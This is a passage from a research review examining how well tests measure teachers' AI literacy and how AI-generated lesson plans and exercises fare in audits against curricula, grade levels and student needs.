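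Tests of this kind go out of date quickly. In one GLAT question, test-takers decide whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately. In 2024 the obvious answer was yes, because the model's training data stopped at a certain date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a teacher who knows current tools well could answer no and lose the mark. Adaptations such as the Education University of Hong Kong's *Self-Test for AI Literacy* have the same problem unless somebody keeps revising the questions.

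### What teachers and trainees scored

Ding, Kim and Allday (2024), in *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals*, tested 186 people in the southern United States between June and September 2023. About a fifth were serving teachers and almost all the rest were trainees. The average score on the final 25 questions, most of them true-or-false, was 65 per cent, although the paper's discussion section contradicts its results by giving more than 80 per cent. Serving teachers outscored trainees by less than one question.

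Ninety-one per cent of the teachers knew that self-driving cars are narrow AI, which does particular tasks, but only 6 per cent rejected the statement that voice assistants such as Alexa are general AI, which could do any intellectual task that a person can. Ding and colleagues conclude that teachers lack a basic understanding of the distinction. Teachers who were unsure may instead have tended to tick "true". The five best-answered questions were all true-or-false statements, and four of them were true. Three of the five worst-answered questions were also true-or-false statements, and all three were false.

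This test is weaker than GLAT in other ways. Only nine of its 25 questions would have met the cut-off for discrimination that Jin and colleagues used, although the two teams may have calculated discrimination differently. The questions cover washing machines, robots and sensors, and the researchers seem to have dropped the only statement that named ChatGPT.

*Investigating Preservice STEM Teachers' AI Literacy and Self-Efficacy Beliefs* (Aksit, Akoglu and Aydin, 2025) reports a test of 180 trainee teachers of science, mathematics and computing at one university in Istanbul, Türkiye. Other researchers had validated the 28-question test with 1,465 university students in Germany, Britain and the United States. The trainees answered an average of 13.1 questions correctly (47 per cent), and individual scores ranged from 2 to 28. All of them had used an AI tool, and 72 per cent used one often or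 very often. Those who used AI more often scored only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.16).

The American and Turkish averages look far apart, but someone who guesses will get half of a set of true-or-false questions right and only a quarter of a set with four options. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), a study that measured learners' AI literacy with GLAT, corrects for guessing. The standard formula is

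corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (options per question − 1).

If the American test had been entirely true-or-false, the corrected average would be 16.2 − 8.8 = 7.4 out of 25, or 30 per cent. If every Turkish question had had four options, the corrected Turkish average would be 13.1 − 14.9/3 = 8.1 out of 28, or 29 per cent. Both tests included a few questions in other formats, and people do not always guess at random, as the Alexa question suggests. Even so, question format could explain most of the gap between the two groups.

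### Self-ratings compared with scores

Many studies of teachers still use self-ratings. Delcker, Heil and Ifenthaler (2024), in *Evidence-based development of an instrument for the assessment of teachers' self-perceptions*, tested a questionnaire on 480 teachers at German vocational schools in 2021. They state that it measures perceived competence, not performance, but defend the approach by arguing that the two are related.

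Zhang and colleagues measured how closely schoolteachers' test scores are related to their self-ratings. In February 2025 they sent a survey to more than 2,000 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Of the 358 who took the test, 288 also completed the self-rating questionnaire. Both the test and the questionnaire followed the same four-part framework as GLAT. After the researchers removed weak items, the test had 18 multiple-choice questions in three groups, and the questionnaire had 13 statements in four groups. Teachers rated each statement, such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", from 1 to 5.

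The table shows the correlation between each group of self-ratings and each group of test questions, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Self-rating | Test: conceptual understanding | Test: evaluating what AI can do | Test: practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

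All twelve correlations are weak. Even in the strongest, teachers' ratings of their conceptual knowledge account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in their scores for it (r² = 0.058). Teachers' ratings were hardly better at predicting scores on the same topic than scores on other topics. Their ratings of their own ethics, for example, correlated more strongly with their scores for conceptual understanding than with those for practical and ethical use.

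Some of the weakness comes from measurement error, since neither instrument is perfectly reliable. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even with the lowest reliability that Zhang and colleagues report for any group of test questions, the highest correlation rises only to

0.24 / √(0.77 × 0.63) = 0.34.

The researchers then looked for types of teacher using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of scores without defining the groups in advance. They compared models with different numbers of groups and chose six, the number that best balanced fit against complexity. They then assigned each teacher to the group to which that teacher most probably belonged.

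| Group | Teachers | Self-ratings | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrate themselves | 43 (15%) | High | Lower |
| Underrate themselves | 59 (20%) | Low | Near average |
| High on both | 40 (14%) | Moderately high | Similarly high |
| Score better than they rate themselves | 47 (16%) | Average | Relatively strong |
| Near average on both, first group | 37 (13%) | Near average | Near average |
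| Near average on both, second group | 62 (22%) | Near average | Near average |

Zhang and colleagues use the label "balanced" for the 47 teachers who had strong scores and average self-ratings, but these teachers also rated themselves below their results. If they count as underraters, 37 per cent of the sample underrated themselves and 15 per cent overrated themselves.

These terms are relative, however, because the researchers first converted every measure to a scale with an average of zero. Teachers "overrate" themselves if they rank higher among their colleagues on the questionnaire than on the test. The groups would look the same even if all 288 teachers greatly overestimated their skills. Some mismatched groups are also to be expected when two measures are so weakly related.

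Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the 186 teachers who had learned about AI literacy before and the 102 who had not. In the first group, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but had average or lower scores, 38 rated themselves low but had average scores, and 73 had fairly high ratings and scores. In the second group, 30 had low ratings and scores, 33 had average ratings and slightly lower scores, and 39 had high ratings and scores.

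A group low on both measures therefore appeared only among teachers without prior experience. Zhang and colleagues also associate experience with more balanced self-assessment, but their numbers do not support this. Mild overraters made up 40 per cent of the experienced teachers. In their results, Zhang and colleagues report that overestimation appeared only among experienced teachers, but in their discussion they say it was milder among these teachers than among the inexperienced. A single survey also cannot show whether earlier learning caused any of these differences.

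The sample figures behind the comparison also do not add up. The 288 teachers supposedly include about 134 trainees and 186 people with prior experience, but the percentages for the full sample of 358 imply only about 97 and 144. The twelve correlations are more trustworthy because they do not depend on these labels.

In Aksit and colleagues' Turkish sample, test scores also correlated only weakly with AI self-efficacy, which is people's confidence in their ability to use AI (0.11, not statistically significant). Self-efficacy correlated much more strongly with frequency of use (0.48) and interest in AI (0.51). But the self-efficacy scale is not a direct self-rating of knowledge, since it includes statements such as that AI products save the respondent a lot of time.

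*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, September 2026), a review of competent use of generative AI at work, not only by teachers, pooled three correlations between self-ratings and test scores. The correlations were 0.21 (120 people), 0.04 (514) and 0.05 (2,131). All three studies came from one research programme, tested German-speaking adults and used versions of the same self-report questionnaire.

To pool them, Verí converted each correlation *r* to *z* = arctanh *r* and weighted the studies mainly by size. Because the model estimated essentially no variation between the studies beyond chance, each weight is simply the number of people minus three:

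(117 × 0.213 + 511 × 0.040 + 2,128 × 0.050) / 2,756 = 0.055

The pooled correlation is also 0.055 when converted back, and its 95 per cent interval, from −0.047 to 0.156, includes zero. The interval is wide for 2,765 people because the method allows for the uncertainty in estimating differences between studies from only three of them.

The largest study has 77 per cent of the weight, and its reported p-value does not match its correlation and sample size. Without that study, the estimate is 0.107, but the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to be useful. Adding an average of the twelve Taiwanese correlations to the original three gives 0.079, and the interval still includes zero. The relation between self-ratings and test scores may be weak or absent, and these figures do not support using self-ratings, including those in surveys such as TALIS, as a substitute for test scores.

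### Whether the tests measure what adaptation needs

Even a test that improves on self-ratings can miss most of what a teacher does with a generated lesson. In the Year 3 fractions worksheet, the teacher had to notice an unsuitable denominator, a reliance on something the class had not yet learned, and a likely mistake that led to 3/10. None of the sample questions requires this kind of knowledge. The GLAT question about the research summary comes closest, because it involves a habit similar to checking a claim of alignment against the published curriculum. However, choosing "check it" from four options is much easier than checking a worksheet and finding the error.

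Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism of GLAT. Some of its questions use technical terms such as "token" and "retrieval-augmented generation", so a teacher who can use AI well in class may get them wrong because the words are unfamiliar. That seems right, although the idea behind retrieval-augmented generation is useful for adaptation, since a teacher should know whether a tool has looked up the curriculum. Zhang and colleagues' own questions describe classroom situations but are not specific to a subject or age group, and they plan to write versions that are.

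Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, argue that knowledge tests measure recall, not performance on a realistic task. They studied 87 educators in higher education who built 214 chatbots during an online course on AI. When users tried the chatbots, some gave away answers they should have withheld, and 92 per cent of these failures occurred in chatbots whose instructions already told them not to give direct answers. The educators knew which instruction to write, but only 23 per cent ever went through repeated rounds of testing and revision on any of their chatbots.

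These educators would probably have correctly answered a multiple-choice question about how to write instructions. But they did not take a knowledge test, so the study cannot show how well scores predict behaviour. They were also building a chatbot for adult students, which is a different task from adapting a worksheet for children.

Searches of research archives and the web found no test in which teachers find and repair the faults in a generated lesson for a stated curriculum. One may exist, perhaps among tests that ask teachers to respond to classroom scenarios. Several studies come close:

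- *Developing and Validating an AI-TPACK Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a scoring guide with 14 criteria for real teaching materials. The researchers developed it using 60 pieces of work by teacher educators, and different raters agreed closely. It measures the quality of finished work, not whether someone can spot the errors in a draft.
- Cooper (2026), in *Music teachers' labeling accuracy and quality ratings of lesson plans*, asked music teachers to identify which plans came from AI and to rate their quality. According to a summary in *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), the teachers struggled to tell them apart but gave the human plans higher ratings. A teacher can adapt a plan well without knowing who wrote it.
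- In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), trainee physics teachers discussed a generated teaching sequence on acoustics for grade 10. The researchers recorded how helpful and how good the trainees thought ChatGPT's content was, with no list of faults against which to score them.

In a direct test, teachers could correct a generated lesson with known faults, using the relevant page of the curriculum and a description of the class. Markers would count the faults each teacher found, subtract points for "corrections" to things that were already right, and judge the repaired lesson without knowing who had repaired it. Half the teachers could be told that a chatbot wrote the lesson, and the other half that a colleague did. If knowledge of AI helps teachers find faults, high scorers on a test such as GLAT should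 outperform low scorers by a wider margin when they know that the lesson came from a chatbot. If the margin is the same with both labels, it probably comes from something else, such as subject knowledge or careful reading.

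## Audits of AI-generated lessons against curricula and student needs

In an audit, researchers collect a batch of AI-generated lessons and exercises before teachers have changed them, score each one against a rubric or a curriculum, and count the faults. The results give some idea of how much work a draft leaves for the teacher, which surveys and knowledge tests cannot show.

### The Massachusetts civics audit

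Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, audited AI-generated lesson plans for Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics course, for students aged 13 or 14. In August 2024 they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for two plans on each of the course's 53 standards. One prompt was "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the name of the standard, and the other asked for a "highly interactive" plan.

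This should have produced 318 plans, but Google was restricting what Gemini could generate about elections that year, and eight plans are missing. The journal's counts for the three chatbots (106, 106 and 98) add up to 310, while the researchers' article for a general audience, Gettysburg Connection's *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, gives a total of 311.

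Trust and colleagues modelled their prompts on an informal survey of ten local history teachers. Most of the teachers wrote a single broad request, and only two said they would follow up with a second prompt. However, the teachers' sample requests named a grade, and one gave the lesson length, while the audit's prompts included neither. The audit therefore tested prompts close to the least detailed ones a teacher would type.

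The researchers sorted all 2,230 activities by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from recalling facts to producing original work. They ignored the chatbots' verbs, because an activity that told students to "analyze" often only required them to explain. Where a section listed several options, they coded the most demanding one. Two researchers coded every plan and two others checked the codes, but they do not report how often they agreed before discussing a case.

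| Level | Example | In class | Homework and extension | Share of all activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Listen to a presentation on elections | 1,002 | 8 | 45% |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 378 | 84 | 21% |
| Apply | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 412 | 133 | 24% |
| Analyse | Study how political cartoons portray civic and private life | 72 | 13 | 4% |
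| Evaluate | Use primary sources to assess Native American influence on US government | 30 | 1 | 1% |
| Create | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional protections | 38 | 60 | 4% |

The lower three levels account for 2,017 activities, or 90 per cent, which leaves 213 at the higher levels (the table's rows add up to 214). Per plan, that is

2,230 / 310 = 7.2 activities, of which 213 / 310 = 0.7 were at a higher level.

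About a third of the higher-level activities were homework or optional extensions. Only 140 were for use in class, so at least 170 of the 310 plans had no higher-level classroom activity. Extensions often listed several ideas under one heading, so the rule of coding the most demanding option inflated their ratings. In Gemini's plans, 85 per cent of extension sections counted as higher-level, compared with 9 per cent of classroom activities.

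Asking for a "highly interactive" plan made little difference. In Gemini's plans, the share of activities at the lowest level fell from 61 to 43 per cent, but the share at the highest level also fell slightly, from 9 to 8 per cent. Gemini's plans were also repetitive, with 15 of the 57 "create" activities asking students to invent a hypothetical scenario about the topic.

Trust and colleagues also looked for multicultural content, using a four-level scale by the education researcher James Banks. At the lowest level a lesson mentions a few notable people, and at the highest students take action on a social problem. Only 144 activities (6 per cent) had any specific multicultural content, and more than half of the plans had none. Almost all of this content was at the second level, where a lesson adds a group's history but does not examine events from that group's point of view. One ChatGPT plan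 on civil rights for race, gender and disability left out the Americans with Disabilities Act and every activist for women's or disability rights.

That omission is a fault however the standard is read. The percentages are harder to judge, because teachers have to explain a topic before students can analyse it, and nobody has established what share of a good lesson should be recall. The coding also counts a two-minute warm-up the same as a half-hour debate. Some standards, such as those on the structure of local government, leave less room for multicultural content than others.

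### Newer models and fuller prompts

The three chatbots now run on much more capable models, and nobody appears to have repeated the civics audit with the models of 2026. In the closest study, on physics, *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) collected 15 plans on the electromagnetic spectrum from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts were much more detailed than those in the civics audit. They specified a 60-minute lesson for a mixed-ability class, with clear objectives, differentiation, demonstrations, assessment and a closing reflection. The learning objectives still clustered at "remember" and "understand".

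This is weak evidence. Liu worked alone, scored everything with software, and dated the plans to June 2025, before either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available. The study covered one topic, with one plan for each combination of model and prompt template, so the differences Liu reports between templates may be due to chance. The prompts never asked for analysis or evaluation, so the result shows at most what models do by default. A teacher who wants two activities at the "evaluate" level can ask for them.

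Liu's literature review describes a better test of prompting, in which Dornburg and Davin (2025) gave ChatGPT five increasingly detailed prompts for foreign-language lessons. The plans from the first few prompts sometimes left out assessment or did not match activities to objectives. Plans were much more complete when the prompt included a rubric or step-by-step instructions, but the activities still did not build from easier to harder thinking. That progression depends on how the parts of a lesson fit together, which is difficult to put on a checklist.

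*Evaluating Generalist Conversational AI Against Foundational Models* reports similar results for four more recent models, from October 2025, on complex instructional design tasks. Their facts were reliable, but their assessments did not consistently test what the lesson had taught, and the models often fell short on accessibility. In 2024, by contrast, Powell and Courchesne found factual errors and invented resources in ChatGPT's first-grade science plans, according to Liu. The tasks differed, so this is only a hint that factual errors have become less common while design problems persist.

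### Whether an exercise meets its standard

The civics audit assumed that a plan with the right title covered the standard. In *MathFish*, Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption for mathematics exercises. They collected prompts from six teachers, turned them into templates and inserted standards from the Common Core, the curriculum standards shared by many American states. Three models each wrote 100 problems. Sixteen teachers experienced in reviewing curricula then judged whether each problem matched its standard, taking 5 to 15 minutes per problem. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the same problems.

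| Model that wrote the problems | Teachers: full match | Teachers: full or partial match | GPT-4: full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19% | 64% | 76% |
| Mixtral | 35% | 80% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 85% | 96% |

Every prompt contained the wording of the standard, but the model still made some simple errors. One first-grade standard limits sums to 20, and the model wrote a problem about 11 and 12 beads. Another standard asks students to know the formulas for a circle's area and circumference, but the problem supplied them. Other problems covered only half of the standard, such as addition without subtraction. The researchers acknowledge that teachers normally use several problems to cover one standard, so counting partial coverage as failure makes the results look worse than they are.

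The right-hand column shows the risk of asking a chatbot to check its own work. GPT-4 approved 96 of its own problems and the teachers approved 52, so at least 44 of those GPT-4 approved were not a full match in the teachers' judgment. GPT-4 also did badly at matching standards to problems written by people, finding exactly the right set for only 5 per cent of them. Most of its answers were in the right area of mathematics, but only 45 per cent were in the right grade. The grade matters in cases like the Year 3 fractions lesson, where the topic was right but the denominators belonged two years later.

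These are old models, and stronger ones may well do better on both tasks. Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, tested a slightly newer one, GPT-4o-mini, for the education software company Edmentum. They took 3,011 test questions for kindergarten to grade 5 that experts had matched to a skill, and paired each with three wrong skills: one from another subject, one from another area of the same subject, and one closely related to the correct skill. The model had to label each pair "aligned" or "misaligned".

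The abstract puts its success at 83 to 94 per cent of cases. Those numbers match the range of F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged pairs that really are misaligned) and recall (the share of misaligned pairs that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Three-quarters of the pairs were misaligned. A program that always answered "misaligned" would therefore have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86. GPT-4o-mini's lowest scores, 0.83 in third-grade reading and 0.85 in kindergarten mathematics, are below this. The separate error rates are more informative. In kindergarten mathematics, the model flagged 77 per cent of the misaligned pairs and passed 90 per cent of the aligned ones. If half of a teacher's generated exercises fit the standard, roughly the rate that teachers found for GPT-4's problems, then the chance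 that an exercise fits once this checker has passed it is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.80.

So one in five approved exercises would still be wrong. The share might be higher in practice, because a third of the mismatches in the experiment were as obvious as a fractions question paired with a reading skill, and a chatbot's real errors are usually closer to the right skill. The checker did better when it had fewer skills to choose from. After software narrowed the list to the skills most similar in meaning to the question, the right one was among the top five suggestions more than 95 per cent of the time. That could help a teacher find the relevant line of a long curriculum document, though the teacher would still have to choose among the suggestions.

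Audits of whole lessons against official curricula have been smaller. Liu describes two. Baytak (2024) compared 18 seventh-grade lesson plans from ChatGPT and Gemini with New Jersey's standards and found that their objectives were narrower and rarely referred to any standard. Kahraman and Kıyıcı (2025) compared generated science lessons with Turkey's national curriculum. The lessons addressed its objectives and included real-world contexts, but they were not differentiated for students with different needs and included no checks of students' understanding along the way.

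Companies often promise that their products for teachers align with curricula. EdReports, an American non-profit that reviews curriculum materials, examined public information from ten providers for *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026). It found little about how generated resources fit the standards, pace and sequence of the surrounding curriculum. Providers often cited research done on a product before they added AI to it. EdReports also found no standard way to compare the teaching quality of AI features, although several schemes certify privacy and safety. It did not test any products, and the companies may have better evidence that they have not published.

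### Retrieval in Malay and Bangla

Retrieval should help most where a curriculum is poorly represented in the training data. Abdul Wahid, Nadim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics*, using GPT-4o and a first-year secondary school chapter on rational numbers. They generated 100 questions in Malay with each of four methods. Two used a prompt that named only the year and topic. The other two retrieved passages from 84 pages of teachers' notes and added them to the prompt.

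The researchers scored the questions against the education ministry's one-page teaching plan for the chapter. Software turned each question and each learning objective into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (**q** and **s**) and calculated

similarity = (**q** · **s**) / (|**q**| |**s**|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Each question's score was its similarity to the closest objective. A second program tried to answer the question using only the one-page plan. The question counted as valid if the program found relevant text and produced a plausible answer.

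| Method | Average similarity | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.55 | 12% |
| Prompt with a fixed output format | 0.58 | 15% |
| Retrieval with standard software | 0.86 | 92% |
| Retrieval that kept each worked example in one piece | 0.89 | 96% |

The gap is very large, but it probably exaggerates the benefit to a class. No teacher reviewed the questions, and both measures favour questions that repeat the wording of official documents. The program might fail to answer a sum such as −3 + 5 from a page that lists only objectives, even though the sum is clearly on the syllabus. The researchers describe the questions generated without retrieval as broadly correct but generic, a milder criticism than "12 per cent valid" suggests.

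The comparison also omits a simpler alternative, in which a teacher pastes the one-page plan into an ordinary prompt. If this worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from including the curriculum in the prompt, and a school would not need special software for a single chapter. Retrieval would still be useful when a document is too long to paste or when teachers do not know which page they need.

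*TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system that generates questions from scanned Bangla science textbooks and withholds a question if the passages it finds do not cover the request well enough. The system withheld 31 per cent of questions when it searched only by similarity of meaning, 19 per cent when it searched only for matching keywords, and 13 per cent when it combined the two methods. Exact terms evidently matter in a textbook, and a search by meaning can fail to distinguish between them, as it might with England's nearly identical Year 3 and Year 4 statements on fractions. The three percentages match 5, 3 and 2 out of 16, which suggests that the test was small.

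With this safeguard switched off, the system always produced a question, but the passages it used covered less of what the request needed. A teacher using such a tool would get more questions, with no indication of which ones were poorly supported.

### Imitating two mathematics teachers

Curriculum documents do not describe how a particular teacher likes to teach. In *AI Predicting Lesson Plans*, Bialik, Jackson and Dietiker (2026) gave a model that information for two high-school mathematics teachers near Boston. Ms Templeton prefers to explain new ideas herself, while Ms Schneider prefers students to discover them (both names are pseudonyms). Each teacher had planned four lessons on systems of equations, using a different textbook for each lesson.

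The researchers gave ChatGPT-o3 three of the textbook lessons, the teacher's own plans for them, and the transcript of an interview about her teaching. They then gave it the fourth lesson and had it predict her plan. They did this twice for each teacher, once with a textbook that suited her approach and once with one that did not.

The predicted plans followed nearly the same order of activities as the real ones. When Ms Schneider's textbook favoured explanation, the model's plan still had students explore the new ideas, as her own plan did. The plans matched more closely when the textbook suited the teacher. The model also added things the teachers had not planned, including an exit ticket (a short question at the end of class) in three of the four lessons.

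Bialik and colleagues conclude that the AI plans were consistently more student-driven than the teachers' own, but their figures are less clear for Ms Schneider. Student exploration of new content made up a smaller share of the AI versions of her two plans (40 rather than 44 per cent in one, 33 rather than 50 per cent in the other). These versions counted as more student-driven mainly because they contained less teacher explanation. In one of Ms Templeton's lessons, the extra student activity was practice of old material, which rose from 40 to 63 per cent. Since a plan has perhaps ten parts, adding or removing one changes these shares a lot.

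The study did not test the model with the textbook but without the teacher's plans and interview, so it cannot show how much they contributed. Mathematics lessons commonly move from a warm-up to explanation, worked examples and practice, and a model might have produced that order without them. The prediction about Ms Schneider and the unsuitable textbook is better evidence that the plans and interview had an effect, because the textbook alone would have led to a different prediction.

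A generated plan can also resemble the teacher's without being a good plan. Ms Templeton mistook one textbook lesson for a review and planned no new content, although its designers had meant students to discover new ideas through the activities. The model's plan did include new content, whereas an accurate imitation of hers would have repeated the mistake.

### Reading level

Teachers often ask for texts at a certain grade level, which models have long had trouble producing. *Know Your Audience* (2023) reports that four popular models missed the reading levels specified in prompts, and warns that standard readability formulas are not entirely reliable. *Classroom AI* (2026) cites several later studies in which models drifted towards high-school or college level even when the prompt named a lower grade.

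*EduAdapt* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) tested nine small, freely available models on science questions for grades 1 to 12. Each prompt stated the grade, and three larger models scored the written answers from 1 to 10. The best model, Mistral Small, scored 6.2 for grades 1 and 2, 7.1 for grades 3 to 5, and 8.4 for grades 9 to 12. On multiple-choice questions, however, it was right 86 per cent of the time for both the youngest and the oldest pupils. Its lower written scores for younger pupils therefore apparently reflect weaker explanations rather than a weaker grasp of the science.

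Part of this gap may come from the test itself. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia articles, and human reviewers rated the material for grades 1 and 2 lower (7.7) than the material for grades 9 to 12 (8.9). The models are also far smaller than those behind the tools teachers use. Better training seems able to correct much of the problem. *Classroom AI* reports strong results at every grade, including the lowest, after a model was trained further on seven measures of whether an answer suits the grade.

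The most recent figures for a commercial product come from *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool* (Rohlfs and O'Keefe, 2026), written by two employees of MagicSchool, an American company that sells AI tools to schools. The paper responds to an outside test of the company's generator of informational texts, which used 100 prompts for third grade. In that test, 66 per cent of the texts were at the right level, with 87 per cent in social studies and 35 per cent in science. MagicSchool repeated the test with nine tools and about 12,000 evaluations. Science for young children was again the hardest case, but the tools for students produced material at grade level between 70 and 100 per cent of the time.

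The company then changed its tools' standing instructions. For the youngest children, for instance, the tools now aim for sentences of 8 to 10 words and mostly one-syllable vocabulary. Rohlfs and O'Keefe report better results after the change. These are the features that readability formulas count. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text, is

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

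The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives "Heat is not a thing but a flow" a grade of −0.7, below the first year of school, because the sentence has only eight words of one syllable each. Few six-year-olds would understand it. Conversely, a third-grade text on the water cycle may need the word "evaporation", which raises its score, but removing the word would remove part of the lesson.

Learning Commons, which publishes software for evaluating AI-generated classroom texts, warns that a text can appear to suit a grade and still place the wrong demands on readers. Its evaluators therefore also assess features such as how a text is organised and how its ideas connect. Tools that simplify an existing text can damage those connections. For example, splitting "The plant wilted because no rain fell" into two short sentences improves the readability score but removes "because", the word that links cause and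 effect. *Simplifying Middle-Grade Texts Using AI Extensions*, presented at a conference in April 2026, examines how such browser tools affect vocabulary and cohesion.

### Disability, language and bias

Few audits have scored AI-generated materials for students with disabilities, and much of the concern is that the tools lack relevant information. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media for children, rated AI assistants for teachers a moderate risk overall after testing Google Classroom's Gemini assistant, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. Its *AI Teacher Assistants* recommends against using them to write individual education programmes, the American plans that set out a disabled student's goals and support. Writing one requires combining information from several people over a long period, and the tool has only what the teacher typed. Teachers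 do use AI for parts of this work, including drafting goals, according to a RAND survey cited in Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

A general lesson plan can at least include common supports such as captions, larger print or a choice of how to answer. The weak accessibility results in October 2025 suggest that models did not reliably include these without a reminder. Choosing support for a particular student also requires information about that student, for example that a deaf student reads two years below grade level and does better with an interpreter.

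The same difficulty arises with students who are learning the language of instruction, and audits of materials for them are even harder to find. Research on reading levels is only partly relevant, because a tool that lowers the "grade level" may simplify the subject content along with the language. A fourteen-year-old who has just arrived from Syria may need simple English but the same algebra as everyone else. Naeem and colleagues found something similar when they examined generated questions they had rejected. The questions for the youngest grades often used clear language but had drifted from the science to everyday details. An audit for language learners would have to score the language and the subject content separately.

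Bias is difficult to detect in a single draft. Common Sense Media tested tools in Gemini and MagicSchool that suggest how to respond to a student's behaviour. Testers entered a prompt about an aggressive student who struggled with reading, 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans. According to Chalkbeat, the plans for Black-coded names were more punitive. Gemini's plan for "Annie" suggested calm, consistent responses to aggression, while its plan for "Lakeesha" called for "immediate" responses.

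Both companies told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result, though Google switched off the shortcut to the tool while it did more testing. A model's output varies from run to run, so a few contrasting examples are weak evidence, and Chalkbeat does not give the size of the average difference. If there is a difference, a teacher who reads only Lakeesha's plan cannot see it. Leaving out the student's name, as MagicSchool tells its users to do, removes the only thing that differed between the prompts.

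The testers also found lesson plans that relied on stereotypes or gave a sanitised version of history. These faults are easier to see in a single draft if the teacher knows the history. They may be harder to spot in lessons on topics outside North America and Europe. Trust and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots are less accurate on the history of some regions, notably sub-Saharan Africa. Teachers there may also have fewer local materials to check a draft against.

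### Faults that a better tool can remove

A better model or prompt could remove a fault if a skilled teacher from another school could find and correct it using the draft, the prompt and the published curriculum, without ever having met the class. In such cases, the tool already has, or could easily retrieve, the information it needs. Examples include the 23 beads in a problem limited to 20, the omission of the Americans with Disabilities Act from a civil rights lesson, and the lack of higher-level activities in the civics plans.

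| Fault | Could the visiting teacher correct it? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers outside the limits of the standard | Yes | Better model, or a separate check |
| Mostly recall activities | Yes | Fuller prompt |
| Text too hard for the stated grade | Mostly | Better training or standing instructions |
| Method differs from the national textbook | Yes, with the textbook | Retrieval |
| Topic comes before the school has taught what it depends on | Only with the school's plan | Retrieval, if the school has written the plan down |
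| Misses a misconception common in this class | No | Information from the teacher |
| Support does not suit a particular disabled student | No | Information from the teacher, and perhaps no AI draft |

Better models should steadily reduce the faults in the first rows. For the last two, a more capable model can help mainly by asking questions. If a teacher types "Write a lesson on adding fractions", it could ask what the class did last week instead of assuming. The teacher would then spend some of the editing time answering questions instead, and this helps only if the teacher knows the answers and privacy rules allow sharing them.

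Giving an AI tool more information does not always improve its output. In the behaviour plans, the student's name gave the tool no useful information and may have made its advice worse. Imitating Ms Templeton's plans more closely would have carried over a mistake. More context also creates more opportunities for error, since a model may follow last year's teaching plan or apply one student's support to the whole class.

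### What audits leave out

Most audits score only AI-generated material. Without scores for human-written lessons on the same rubric, readers cannot tell whether having 90 per cent of activities at the lower levels is worse than usual. Trust and colleagues cite several studies that found low to moderate quality, poor alignment with standards and neglect of marginalised groups in lessons from the website Teachers Pay Teachers. These are largely the same faults found in AI-generated lessons, but the studies used different rubrics and samples, so they do not show which source is better.

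The *MathFish* experiment has a similar gap. Lucy and colleagues had many human-written problems from two well-regarded curricula, but they treated the publishers' labels as correct and did not have teachers judge those problems blind alongside the generated ones. The teachers might have found a full match in 90 per cent of the published problems, or in only 70 per cent, given how strictly they read the standards. Trials in which raters judge AI-assisted and ordinary lessons without knowing their origin come closer to providing this comparison.

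*SciEval* (2026) points out that most work on language models and lesson plans has tried to generate plans, not evaluate them against standards, which may partly explain the shortage of comparisons. The datasets used in that work consist mainly of good plans and have few of the poor or borderline ones needed to train and test an automatic judge.

The number of faults in a lesson is also a poor measure of how long they take to correct. A teacher can replace 11 and 12 beads with smaller numbers in a few seconds, but rewriting a lesson on westward expansion to include the people whose land the settlers took may require an evening of reading. An audit might record one fault in each. It also cannot show whether the teacher would notice either fault, or would keep only a good opening question from the draft. Researchers would have to watch teachers work to find that out.

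## Field studies of how teachers adapt AI-generated materials

Few researchers have watched teachers adapt a generated lesson from start to finish. Most field studies rely on logs of what teachers typed or saved, and on interviews, surveys and journals. A log can show that a teacher left a plan unchanged on the screen, but not what happened in the lesson, and an interview gives only the teacher's account.

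### Shiksha Copilot in Karnataka

One of the largest field studies, *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), took place in the southern Indian state of Karnataka. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 1,043 teachers in 757 government schools tried a lesson-planning tool. Most of the schools had few devices and little teaching material. All the teachers taught in Kannada, the state's main language, and some schools also had English-medium classes.

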